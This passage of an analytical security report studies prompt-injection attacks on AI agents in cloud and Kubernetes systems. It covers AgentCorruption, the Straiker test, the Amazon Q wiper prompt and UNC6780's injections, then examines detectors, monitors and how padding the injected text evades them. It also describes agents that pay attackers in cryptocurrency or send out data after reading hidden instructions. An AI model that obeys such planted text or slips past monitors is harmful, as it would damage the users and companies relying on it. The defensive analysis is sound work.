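AgentCorruption provides stronger evidence about real systems than Straiker's test. Zenity built the agent, but AWS supplied the metadata service and the default role, and any customer who accepted the defaults had both. Straiker's testers themselves chose the agent's permissions and left out admission control. Some companies surely run clusters like this, but the test doesn't show how many.

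The demonstrations also do not give a useful success rate for the injection. Even one success in a single attempt would be statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. The result is less informative still if a team tried several wordings and presented the one that worked. For a defender who expects repeated attempts, this uncertainty matters less than the later steps, whose results depended on fixed permissions.

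Both companies also had a commercial interest in the subject. Straiker sells protection for AI agents, and Zenity (2025) announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, 23 days before its first report to AWS.

Commercial interest is more likely to affect which attacks a company publishes and how it describes them than whether the technical findings are true. AWS confirmed the metadata behaviour by saying it was documented, and Unit 42 and Mitigant described similar roles, although they are sellers too. The phrase "a single prompt", common in coverage of AgentCorruption, draws attention to the injection and away from the role, whose permissions a customer could have narrowed without buying anything.

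Spcnet.it reports no known exploitation of AgentCorruption by criminals. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker using the stolen role would have appeared in AWS's records as a valid identity making permitted requests. BeyondTrust says its attack on the software kit could likewise look like legitimate application activity in AWS's logs.

### One control for each attack

Neither attack crossed all four layers. AgentCorruption went from code through the microVM into the cloud account and involved no customer-run cluster. Straiker's attack went from code through the cluster to the host, and Straiker described no move into the cloud account. A control that stops one attack may therefore have no effect on the other.

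| Control | Effect on AgentCorruption | Effect on Straiker's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud role limited to the agent's own resources | Stops the spread to other agents | None on the privileged container |
| Metadata service version 2 | Stops tools that only fetch pages, but not a shell tool | None |
| Admission rule against privileged containers | None | Stops this route to the host |
| No right to create workloads | None | Stops the deployment, but also many legitimate repairs |
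| List of permitted destinations | Blocks the upload to the researchers' server, but not a reply in the chat | None on the encryption of files |

The most useful single control against AgentCorruption is a narrow role. With a narrow role, the attacker could still have stolen the public agent's credentials but could not have used them to read or change other agents. Cornelißen reaches the same conclusion. However, a narrow role would not always keep the damage small. The retailer's assistant needs to read every customer's orders, so even a role limited to that assistant would expose all of them.

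For Straiker's attack, admission control is the better choice, because it can reject a privileged container while still allowing the agent to make ordinary repairs. Kubernetes has a built-in check that an operator turns on by adding a label to a namespace. Even the milder of its two restrictive rule sets, "baseline", rejects privileged containers. The operator has to set the check to enforce the rules, because the container still runs if the check is set only to warn or to add a note to the audit log.

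The agent must also be unable to change the check. An agent with permission to edit namespaces could remove the label and then deploy the container. It could also use a namespace that the operator has exempted for network software or runtime sensors. Straiker's agent had broad permissions, so an admission rule might not have worked reliably unless the testers restricted those too.

Even with a rule against privileged containers, the agent could have deployed an unprivileged one that ran the attacker's program, contacted other services in the cluster or used another service account in the namespace. Some admission software can also limit containers to images from the company's own registry. This would block an image that the attacker had prepared elsewhere, but the attacker might still find an approved image with a shell and supply the commands to run in it.

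Both main controls are a small burden compared with the damage they prevent, but they need upkeep. Someone has to add a permission whenever an agent gets a new task, and people under pressure tend to grant a broad one. Cluster operators have to decide which programs to exempt from the admission rule and review the list when those programs change.

### Roles limited to the current user

A role limited to one agent still has to cover all of that agent's users. AWS's stricter advice is that a role should have no more privileges than the person calling the agent. One fixed role can't meet that standard when thousands of customers share an assistant, so the permissions have to change with each request.

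In August 2026, AWS described a way to limit AI agents' data access on AgentCore, as reported in Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026). In its example, sales and finance staff use the same agent. When an employee logs in, the login service adds the employee's department to a signed token. AgentCore checks the token before the request reaches the agent. The agent passes this information on when it requests data, and the database or other service decides which records the employee may see.

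The agent can then request any record, but a sales employee's session gets only sales records. AWS says that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". This claim is reasonable for records the user isn't allowed to read, but it doesn't cover harmful actions the user is allowed to take, such as a support manager exporting customer records.

The strength of the boundary also varies by service. AWS can limit access in a DynamoDB database to one department's records, and Salesforce, a customer data service, can apply its own sharing rules. For Bedrock's document stores, the example filters documents by label, and AWS notes that this control works in the application layer. A faulty application could omit the filter. For stricter isolation, AWS recommends separate document stores with their own permissions.

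AgentCorruption exposes another possible gap. An attacker who steals the agent's execution role from the metadata service can bypass the per-user permissions if that role still has broad access to the database. The execution role should therefore have almost no access to data, and the agent should read records only with credentials issued for the current user. The service that issues those credentials must require the user's signed token. Otherwise, an attacker with the execution role could request credentials for any user.

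For the retailer, the token would carry the customer's account number. An attacker who hijacked one conversation could then read only the orders that customer could already see. Using such tokens would make the application more complex, and the nightly jobs, which run without a user, would still need their own fixed roles.

By the end of 2026, AWS was promoting this approach more widely. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote on 23 November that an agent working for an employee should have at most the employee's permissions and that many jobs need fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). At its annual conference, AWS then announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, as ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports. Separate identities make it easier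 to write narrow roles and to see which agent made a request, but a company can still give any of them access to everything.

Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Observer that customers should seek independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls. A company can easily do part of this without buying a product, by taking the credentials of a test agent's role and trying to list the other agents, call them, read their memory and fetch their secrets. The test needs no injected text or model and, unlike an attempt to hijack an agent through chat, should give the same result until someone changes the permissions.

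## Incidents and surveys

Zenity and Straiker attacked agents they had set up themselves. Criminals have used parts of the same chain against real targets, but as of early December 2026 no public incident report appears to document the full chain, in which injected text leads to a privileged tool call, then to cluster or cloud access, and finally to stolen data. In the known cases, either the attack stopped earlier or the attackers got into the cloud without needing a model to follow their instructions.

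### Hostile instructions on real websites

Most field evidence concerns the first step of an attack, putting hostile text where an agent may read it. Google and the security company Forcepoint both searched public websites for such text and published their results in April. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google used an archive of 2–3 billion pages a month. Google found pranks and harmless advice to AI systems, but also attempts to steal API keys and delete files. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests that attackers share tools.

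Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes payloads that Forcepoint found on web pages. One page contained a PayPal link and full instructions for paying a fixed $5,000. Another had instructions for coding assistants to delete files, while a third had only a request that the model credit a named consultant.

Both companies searched for familiar wording, which Google calls "known indirect prompt injection patterns", so they would probably have missed instructions disguised as routine work, like the fake repair steps in Shah's cloud logs. A search of web pages also can't show whether any agent followed the injected instructions.

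SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a site offering a fake Python library, with hidden text telling AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. When Zscaler gave 26 models a payment tool in an isolated test, four of them paid, so the trap could have worked on some agents. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there is no evidence that any agent outside the test paid.

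Freysa, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, sent real money to a stranger after a prompt injection. This happened in a public contest whose organisers invited people to attempt it, and the payment didn't involve a company's cluster or cloud account.

Prompt injection did worse than older methods in an unauthorized campaign against code projects. JankeSec, a personal security blog, lists seven targets. The attacker tried prompt injection on one of them, through a file of standing instructions for Claude, and Claude blocked it. Conventional techniques, such as hiding commands in the names of files and branches, were used against the other six. They let the attacker run commands in two projects, steal an access token from a third and take full control of a fourth. One failed attempt is too little evidence to judge how often prompt injection succeeds, but the attacker clearly didn't depend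 on it.

### The Amazon Q case

In July 2025 an attacker planted destructive instructions in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs inside the editor Visual Studio Code. Someone who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they submitted a change to the extension's public code on 13 July and then received administrator credentials, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). AWS released the altered version, 1.84.0, on 17 July. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times by then, but that total covers every version since its launch.

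AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the planted text contained instructions for the assistant to delete local files, storage buckets, cloud machines and user accounts, described as cleaning the system. If the assistant had followed them on a developer's computer that held AWS credentials, the attack could have passed directly from the code layer into the cloud account.

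In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS explains that the malicious code reached users but could not run because of the attacker's syntax error, and that it changed no customer environments. Because the code never ran, it is unknown whether the model would have refused the instructions or whether permissions on developers' machines would have limited the damage.

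AWS traced the break-in to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the system that built the extension. The token let the attacker add code to the project, and the release process included that code automatically. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released a clean version. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), AWS learned of the problem from outside researchers on 23 July. AWSInsider describes an AWS bulletin dated 19 July, so the company may have known something earlier. If the later date is right, the altered version was public for six days before AWS noticed.

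### UNC6780

TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780, is a criminal group that specialises in supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that in late March 2026 TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular code projects, including Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, which connects applications to different model providers. The group got in through poisoned Python packages and malicious changes submitted to the projects. Its malware collected AWS keys and GitHub tokens from the machines that build software, and the group made money from the stolen credentials through ransomware and extortion gangs. Mandiant responded to numerous cases.

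The group also used trusted release systems, as the Amazon Q attacker had. Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* counts at least seven waves of attacks. In one, the group made a project's own release process build and sign the malicious package, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

Mandiant lists prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners among the group's techniques, according to Help Net Security. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that some of the group's malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the group included them so that a model checking the file would refuse to continue and miss the malicious code below. This attack needs no privileged tool, because it succeeds if the model does nothing.

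UNC6780 combined supply-chain compromise, stolen AI credentials and prompt injection. But Google attributes the theft of AWS keys to the malware, not to a model that followed injected instructions. Coding assistants can often run commands, so some of the group's injections may have led to tool calls, but the step from a tool call to the cloud account is undocumented.

### How far each case went

The table sorts these cases by the links that investigators observed.

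| Links observed | Cases | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Injection only | Hostile web pages; UNC6780's text for AI scanners; Amazon Q, where the text reached users but never ran | Evidence that an agent made a harmful tool call |
| Injection with a tool call | Freysa; possibly UNC6780's attacks on coding assistants | Cluster or cloud access gained through the call |
| Injection with cloud or cluster access | UNC6780 used both | Evidence that one led to the other |
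| Full chain | None found | |

Other attacks on AI software reached valuable systems without prompt injection. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes a suspected North Korean group that altered a settings file for the coding agent Claude Code so that the program downloaded a backdoor when the user started it. Criminals also take over companies' cloud accounts to use the AI services on them. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and that one attacker used a flaw in LiteLLM to turn limited keys into full administrator access.

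The gaps in the table do not mean that companies' systems are safe. While testing clients' own applications, Mandiant found one with a chatbot through which testers could reach cloud resources. The testers typed web code into the chat, and the chatbot handled it safely in its reply. But when they asked it to summarise the application's log, the chatbot loaded the same code in a browser on the client's side, which gave them access to other cloud resources. This was a test, and the hostile text was code for a browser rather than an instruction to a model, but the client had built the system for real use.

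### Injection tools for sale

Criminals are preparing to use indirect injection more widely. In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security company Proofpoint had found injection tools for sale on closed criminal forums. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* puts the starting price at about $150 a month. The tools hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. The calendar version is the most worrying for office workers, because an invitation can appear in a calendar before its owner accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read it.

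Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDF examples as intended. It also says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation rather than observed attacks. It attributes this to criminals having little reason to change while deceiving people works so well. Underhill noted in November, in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation.

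Discussion of related subjects on criminal forums has also grown. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports on a study of 16 such forums by the security company Bitsight from February to August 2026. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%. The rise for injection alone could be much larger or smaller. Forum mentions are also a poor measure of criminal activity. For example, mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the same forums, partly because of police takedowns and moves to closed channels.

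### What the surveys asked

Surveys give much higher numbers than the incident reports. The software company Gravitee surveyed 900 technology leaders in October 2026, and 52% reported a security or privacy incident involving an AI agent. Only 17% gave every agent its own identity, and 6% could revoke a misbehaving agent's access everywhere within an hour.

If the 900 were a random sample, the 52% would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The wording of the question matters far more:

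| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, December 2025 | 750 IT executives and practitioners | An agent-related security or privacy incident, "experienced or suspected", in the past 12 months | 88% |
| Gravitee, October 2026 | 900 technology leaders | An agent security or privacy incident | 52% |
| Okta, 2026 | Executives | An AI-related security issue or close call in the past 12 months | 58% |
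| Survey reported by SecureWorld | Enterprises | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |

Gravitee's two results are 36 points apart. Incidents probably did not become that much rarer in ten months while companies were deploying more agents. The earlier question, as longform.social quotes it, also covered suspected incidents, and the two samples may have differed too.

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* counts close calls, and its question covers all AI, not only agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey in which 29% of enterprises had suffered measurable harm and another 36% had caught the problem in time, so more than half of the combined 65% were near-misses. An agent can also exceed its scope without an attacker. Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop, made over 15,000 calls in less than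 an hour and cost its owner about $50,000. A manager could truthfully report that as an agent incident, although it did not involve prompt injection.

The sponsors have an interest in high numbers. Gravitee (2026) advertised its agent management platform when it announced its earlier survey, and later used the 88% figure to launch a security product. Okta sells identity management. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and announced that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they didn't know about. Token Security, which sells software for finding such agents, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. These interests influence which questions companies ask and which results they publicise, but they don't make the answers false.

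### Identity and revocation

The 17% figure may overstate the problem, because a single agent without its own identity is enough to disqualify a company. Gravitee's earlier survey found an average of about 37 agents per company. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of having its own identity, the chance that all 37 did would be 0.95^37, or about 15%. Companies don't assign identities at random, but the calculation shows that a low figure is compatible with most agents having their own.

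The exceptions still matter, because if two agents share an identity, staff can't cut one off without stopping the other.

Revocation figures also vary with the standard. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 26% of companies could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours. The word "everywhere" may account for much of the difference between these figures and Gravitee's 6%. The retailer could disable its assistant's execution role in minutes, but it would also have to cancel the assistant's keys for the model provider and the ticketing service, remove its service account's permissions, and end any cloud sessions that an attacker had already copied. A security chief might answer "minutes" when thinking of the main role, but when thinking of every key might not be sure that a complete list exists.

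### Attacks that nobody recognises

Incident reports have the opposite fault, because they can include only attacks that someone has recognised. Staff who found the retailer's customer records for sale might trace the theft only as far as the assistant's execution role, because the logs are hard to join. They might then record it as a stolen credential or a badly configured role. Mandiant found in its work with clients that security teams often didn't know which behaviours to monitor in AI systems. Companies also can't report incidents involving agents they don't know they have.

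Unrecognised attacks lower a survey's incident count and loose definitions raise it, but the two errors don't cancel out. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 of 1,000 surveyed companies suffer a cross-layer attack and 10 of them recognise it. Of the 990 that know of no such attack, half report some other trouble with an agent. The survey result is then 10 + 495 = 505 companies with incidents, or 50.5%. If the number of attacked companies doubles to 80 and a quarter still recognise the attack, the result is 20 + 490 = 510, or 51%. A doubling of attacks could therefore go undetected in a survey of this kind, because a half-point rise is well within the margin of error.

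### Which claims about frequency survive

The evidence shows that attackers place hostile instructions on public websites, and that the number Google's search could recognise rose over one winter. Criminals sell tools for indirect injection, and at least one active group has used injection alongside other methods. Many companies have had some trouble with AI agents, and few say they could shut one out completely within an hour.

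No source supports an estimate of how many companies have suffered an attack through all four layers, or of how often an attempted injection leads to one. The lack of a documented case doesn't set an upper limit on either figure, because nobody knows how many investigators had the logs needed to recognise the full chain.

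## Tests of detection and response across layers

To recognise the full chain, an investigator has to connect the wording of an old support ticket to requests that AWS logged under a role's name. Researchers have built several systems that make these connections automatically. Most tests of these systems use only a few staged attacks, and the tests that measure false alarms mostly cover only one layer.

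### A request number in every log

Suppose the retailer's application logs a shared request number with every search, model reply and tool call. An example audit record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also includes a number for the current step, a number for the step that caused it, the caller's identity and permissions, and the outcome. Staff can use the two step numbers to rebuild the order of events even if several steps ran at once.

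The application could carry the number into AWS's logs by obtaining new temporary credentials for each export and using the number as the session's name. CloudTrail records that name with every request signed with those credentials. If an attacker copied the credentials to another computer, the log would still identify the conversation in which they were stolen.

For the attack through a closed ticket, the joined record might look like this (all numbers are invented):

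| Time | Source | Link to the other records | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Application log | Request 4821 | Customer 5530 asks about a cracked screen |
| 10:14:03 | Vector-store log | Request 4821 | The search returns ticket 907, by customer 2214 |
| 10:14:05 | Application log | Request 4821 | The model calls record export and names a storage area |
| 10:14:06 | Cloud audit log | Session name 4821 | The role reads every order |
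| 10:14:09 | Runtime sensor | Pod's identifier and the time | The application connects to object storage |
| 10:14:09 | Flow log | Pod's address and the time | 40 MB leaves for object storage |
| 10:14:09 | Cloud audit log | Session name 4821 | The role writes a file to the named storage area |

Staff who start from the stolen file can follow this record back to customer 2214, who wrote the ticket, but only if the nightly job copied the owner's number into the vector store along with the text. They can match the flow log only roughly, by address and time. An attacker who runs code in the pod can also call AWS without a number, or with someone else's.

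The record is also limited to the retailer's own systems, because the model provider and the ticketing service keep their own logs. Madelein van der Hout of Forrester told Observer that large companies will need to govern agents on different clouds and platforms as one environment, and that the industry has not fully solved this problem.

A log can also record a tool call without its most important argument. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, requires audit records to include the action an agent requested but does not require arguments such as the recipient. A record that met only this minimum would show that the model called the export tool, but not where the file went.

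According to the same work, a company can test whether a log is complete only by comparing it with a record that the agent doesn't write. The retailer could compare its application's list of exports with CloudTrail's list of files the role wrote. A file with no matching export would mean that the application had lost a record or that someone had used the role outside the application.

### An identity for each agent and session

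Any code in the application can change a request number, but a signed credential is harder to forge. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it. If the credential names both the user and the agent, the service can record who authorised the action and which agent carried it out.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual copies of an agent, not just types of agent. Staff could then shut off one hijacked pod while its identical copies kept answering customers.

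Many companies can't yet trace all their agents' actions to a responsible person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could do so in all their environments. The paper's inference that about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability goes too far, because a company that could trace its agents everywhere except in one office program would also fall outside the 28%.

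Even a perfect credential would name the innocent customer, not the ticket's author, so the record must also show where the text came from.

### Tracing text through a graph

A provenance graph uses points to represent things such as tickets, prompts, processes, connections and cloud requests, and lines to show which led to which. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph that also includes an agent's goals, reasoning and decisions. An investigator starts from a suspicious point, traces back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks the permissions along the path.

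Li and colleagues used the graph to reconstruct four staged attacks on the agent program OpenClaw. In one attack, text planted in memory during one session led to misuse of a tool in another session. Since all four scenarios were attacks, they don't show how often the graph would make harmless activity look suspicious.

The graph is also only as reliable as the source of its links. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) has the model state where each argument of a tool call came from. This requires few changes to the application, but an attacker who has hijacked the model could make it name a false source. The software would therefore have to check the model's answers against the text.

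In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) work from the application's source code instead. Their tool, Origin, finds the function call through which hostile text first entered. In one case, a poisoned file had caused an error in a report by the research program GPT-Researcher. The program's log pointed to its document collection but not to the code that had read the file, which could have been any of 1,518 function calls. In each of eight incidents across five applications, Origin narrowed the candidates to the correct call. If the application logs that call's arguments, staff can identify the exact file to remove. If it doesn't, developers learn where to add logging.

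This is a strong result, but it covers only applications whose code fixes the order of steps. In the retailer's assistant, the model chooses the next tool, and Cai and colleagues leave such agents to future research.

### Linking model traffic to the kernel

Application logs miss what happens inside a program the agent starts. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects evidence with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. It copies prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. It also records the processes an agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make.

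AgentSight links a reply to an action by checking whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100–500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether both contain the same file name, address or command. A second language model then checks whether the joined record is suspicious.

In a staged test, a code project's README file led an agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second model identified the attack from the record. Zheng and colleagues tested only this injection and did not measure a false-alarm rate. The second model could itself be vulnerable to injection, since the record it reads may contain the attacker's text.

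AgentSight can lose track of delayed effects. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a job to run an hour later. The operating system's scheduler starts the job, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent, and by then the time window has closed. AgentLoupe labels each interaction with the model and passes the label to the processes, files and connections that follow. The scheduler picked up the label when it opened the agent's file, so the researchers could trace the job's connection back to the original prompt. In their other test, a label linked an instruction saved in one session to a command in the next.

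Labels can spread until they connect almost everything. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and keeping only a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues say they have not measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows files between processes but doesn't read prompts. It can show that an agent's file led to a later action, but not which instruction led to the file. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules from the kernel as well as recording events.

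| System | Slowdown | Evidence on attacks or unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | 0.4–4.9% | Identified one staged injection |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5–8.0% | Traced two staged attacks |
| Agent-Warden | 0.2–3.5% | Rebuilt one chain missing from the application's log |
| ActPlane | 1.9–8.4% | Prevented 74% of behaviour that was unsafe without it, on 361 tasks |

The slowdowns were measured on different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but all are small enough for many companies to accept. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on false alarms. Its policy engine blocked every attack within its scope, along with 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs on two benchmarks. However, it cannot follow data through database queries or background services.

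Most of these tests used coding agents, which often start a new process for a command. The retailer's assistant may serve many customers from one long-running process, so ancestry can't separate their conversations. Timing doesn't help much either. Suppose the assistant handles one conversation a second, each with three model replies, and the replies arrive at random. The chance that another conversation's reply falls within the 500 milliseconds before a tool call is

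1 − e^(−3 × 0.5) ≈ 78%.

With a 100-millisecond window, the chance is still about 26%, so two customers' order lookups could easily be confused. A record export is easier to match because hardly any other reply contains an export call.

Kernel records have two further limits. AgentLoupe's labels exist only in one machine's kernel, so they would be lost when a file is copied to object storage. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) argues that kernel monitoring can enforce fixed prohibitions but lacks the context to decide whether a permitted action matches the user's request.

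### Detectors when attacks are rare

Even with joined records, the retailer must decide which records should trigger an alert. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the tool calls of finished sessions. They also examined 11 earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples, probably far more than in ordinary use.

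One trained detector caught 77.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the same false-alarm rate, the retailer's 86,400 daily conversations would produce more than 16,000 false alerts a day. These results depend partly on the test data, because 27% of the harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. With only ordinary harmless sessions, the share of alerts that were real attacks would rise from 7.6% to 11.7%.

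Attackers could also evade this detector. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected text, the share of attacks it caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, because the detector had learned to associate shorter tool results with attacks. They did not test whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

All the detectors trained on one benchmark performed no better than chance on another. An existing monitor, AlignmentCheck, did better. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, without showing the model the retrieved text. On the second benchmark, at a 2% attack rate, it would raise about nine false alerts for each true one with Llama 3.3 70B, and about two with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But on the first benchmark, Sonnet did slightly worse than Llama.

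*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also cites a detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless activity. The retailer would do better to use scores from such detectors to help sort alerts than to let a single score trigger an alarm by itself.

### Cloud services that combine alerts

AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EKS* (June 2025) announced that GuardDuty can combine signals from a cluster and a cloud account into one finding. For example, it can connect an unusual privileged container in the Kubernetes audit log with suspicious processes inside it, according to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection*. This pattern resembles Straiker's attack, so GuardDuty might have detected it, but AWS's description includes no detection or false-alarm rates.

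The customer has to turn on audit-log or runtime monitoring for the cluster. GuardDuty looks for attacks within a rolling 24-hour window and excludes findings that staff have suppressed. If the retailer suppressed alerts about privileged containers because its network software needs such containers, it could also hide a step in a real attack.

GuardDuty covers prompts less well. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* lists unusual model calls and direct prompt injection among the threats GuardDuty detects. But according to *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, GuardDuty reports injection only when a Bedrock Guardrail, AWS's filter for model traffic, has intervened. The finding's default severity is Low, and AWS states that such findings cannot generate an attack sequence on their own. The retailer uses an outside model without this filter, and the hostile instruction arrives indirectly, in a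 ticket, so GuardDuty would probably report nothing at this step.

It might also miss the theft itself. In a guide to joining its logs, AWS describes a role that normally reads reports but one afternoon reads a thousand customer records. GuardDuty raises no alert, because the role has permission and the calls are valid. AWS recommends that customers list who should read each sensitive storage area and search for bulk reads by anyone else. The retailer's assistant would be on that list, so the search would exclude its reads. Giving record export its own role would help, because a bulk read by the assistant's ordinary role would then stand out.

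CloudTrail events take 5 to 15 minutes to reach the log that this search uses. An export can finish in seconds, so the search can help staff contain an attack but will rarely prevent the first theft.

Microsoft offers similar grouping. One compromised agent might raise three alerts in separate tools, and Microsoft says that connecting its Sentinel and Defender products groups them into one incident. It also says Defender shows how the affected users, agents and resources are related. This should save analysts time, but it can't help if none of the tools raised an alert.

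### Sensors that read prompts

Security companies sell sensors that capture the prompts cloud logs omit. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Detects Threats at the Prompt Layer in Kubernetes AI Applications*, the company's container sensor captures prompts and replies from applications that use OpenAI-compatible software. Analysts can then compare prompt alerts with identity and container records. CrowdStrike says the method adds no delay, but gives no measurements of delay or accuracy.

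Upwind says its product raises an alert when several unusual steps form a chain, such as a suspicious prompt, an unexpected tool call and a connection to a new destination. The 99.88% precision it reports is for recognising traffic bound for a language model, not for detecting attacks.

*How to Detect Prompt Injection in Production AI Agent Workloads* (Rozen, 2026), by ARMO's chief executive, describes the company's approach. It divides an attack into eight stages and proposes linking alerts that share a workload's identity and occur in the expected order. The article reports no test. The approach makes sense for an agent that suddenly starts a shell and reads secrets, but the retailer's export does neither, and the conversations of all the retailer's customers share one workload identity.

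None of these descriptions shows how a product would perform on the retailer's traffic. The retailer could test this by replaying ordinary conversations and staged attacks, and counting the false alerts and the attacks caught.

### Tool calls without a model

A prompt sensor can help only if the attack passes through a prompt. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws they call CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reports that agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel accepted forged tool-call instructions without checking that a model turn had authorised them. In several of the attacks no model ran, so a sensor on the connection to the model would have had nothing to record.

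The attacker needed different access in each case. On AWS, a logged-in user could put a tool call in the last message of a request to a managed AgentCore service. In Google's Agent Development Kit, someone able to alter a session's history could forge a person's approval. Exploiting Vercel's flaws required malicious code already running in the agent's sandbox.

The three companies fixed these flaws, but on 5 August a similar path remained in Strands, AWS's open-source agent library. AWS tells developers to build the message history from their own application, not from input a caller can influence. The advisories don't address whether anyone had used the flaws against a live system.

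A forged call would have no matching model reply in the joined records. The retailer could therefore raise an alert whenever a tool runs without an earlier reply that names the same tool and arguments. Vercel's fix applies this check before the tool runs and accepts a request only if it matches a one-time authorisation from a model event.

This check would not stop the hostile ticket, because a hijacked model itself produces the tool call. Requiring a manager's login would stop both attacks in a customer's session if the export tool itself enforces the rule.

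### Baselines that change

Many detectors compare an agent's activity with a baseline of its normal behaviour. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to start with their riskiest agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning alerts, according to Help Net Security. The agents keep running during that time, so the retailer needs fixed rules from the first day, such as refusing to export records during customer conversations.

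A thirty-day baseline would include only about three exports. An export for a quarterly audit would be missing from roughly two-thirds of such baselines and could later cause a false alarm. If an attack was already under way during those thirty days, the baseline might include it as normal activity.

Normal behaviour also changes when developers add tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from their detectors. As the share of familiar tools fell from 100% to zero, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and another's from 4.5% to 73.7%. When they also hid some tool names during training, the second detector's rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. Training a detector with hidden tool names can therefore prevent many of these false alarms, at least on this benchmark.

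Rozen suggests checking whether a change in behaviour followed a software deployment, and treating it as suspicious if it did not. This would work for the hostile ticket, which changes what the assistant does without a new release. But the planted instructions in Amazon Q arrived in an official release, so a rule that exempted changes following a deployment could have missed the resulting behaviour. The check could also raise false alarms when a model provider updates its model, since this can happen without any change in the retailer's cluster.

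### The privacy cost of prompts

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter. This stops an attacker from erasing evidence but also makes it harder to delete a customer's data on request. Cai and colleagues note that developers often disable complete logging because of privacy concerns and processing overhead.

Kernel sensors such as AgentSight add to the privacy risk because they copy text in unencrypted form. An intruder in the monitoring system could read customers' conversations without attacking the assistant. If a second language model analyses the records, its provider may receive the text too.

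The retailer could reduce this risk by keeping request numbers, ticket numbers and tool arguments for a year, while keeping the full text for less time and restricting access to it more tightly. Staff could still trace an old export to ticket 907 and read the ticket, if it still existed. They would lose the rest of the conversation, which might matter if the attacker had typed the instruction directly.

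### Stopping an attack

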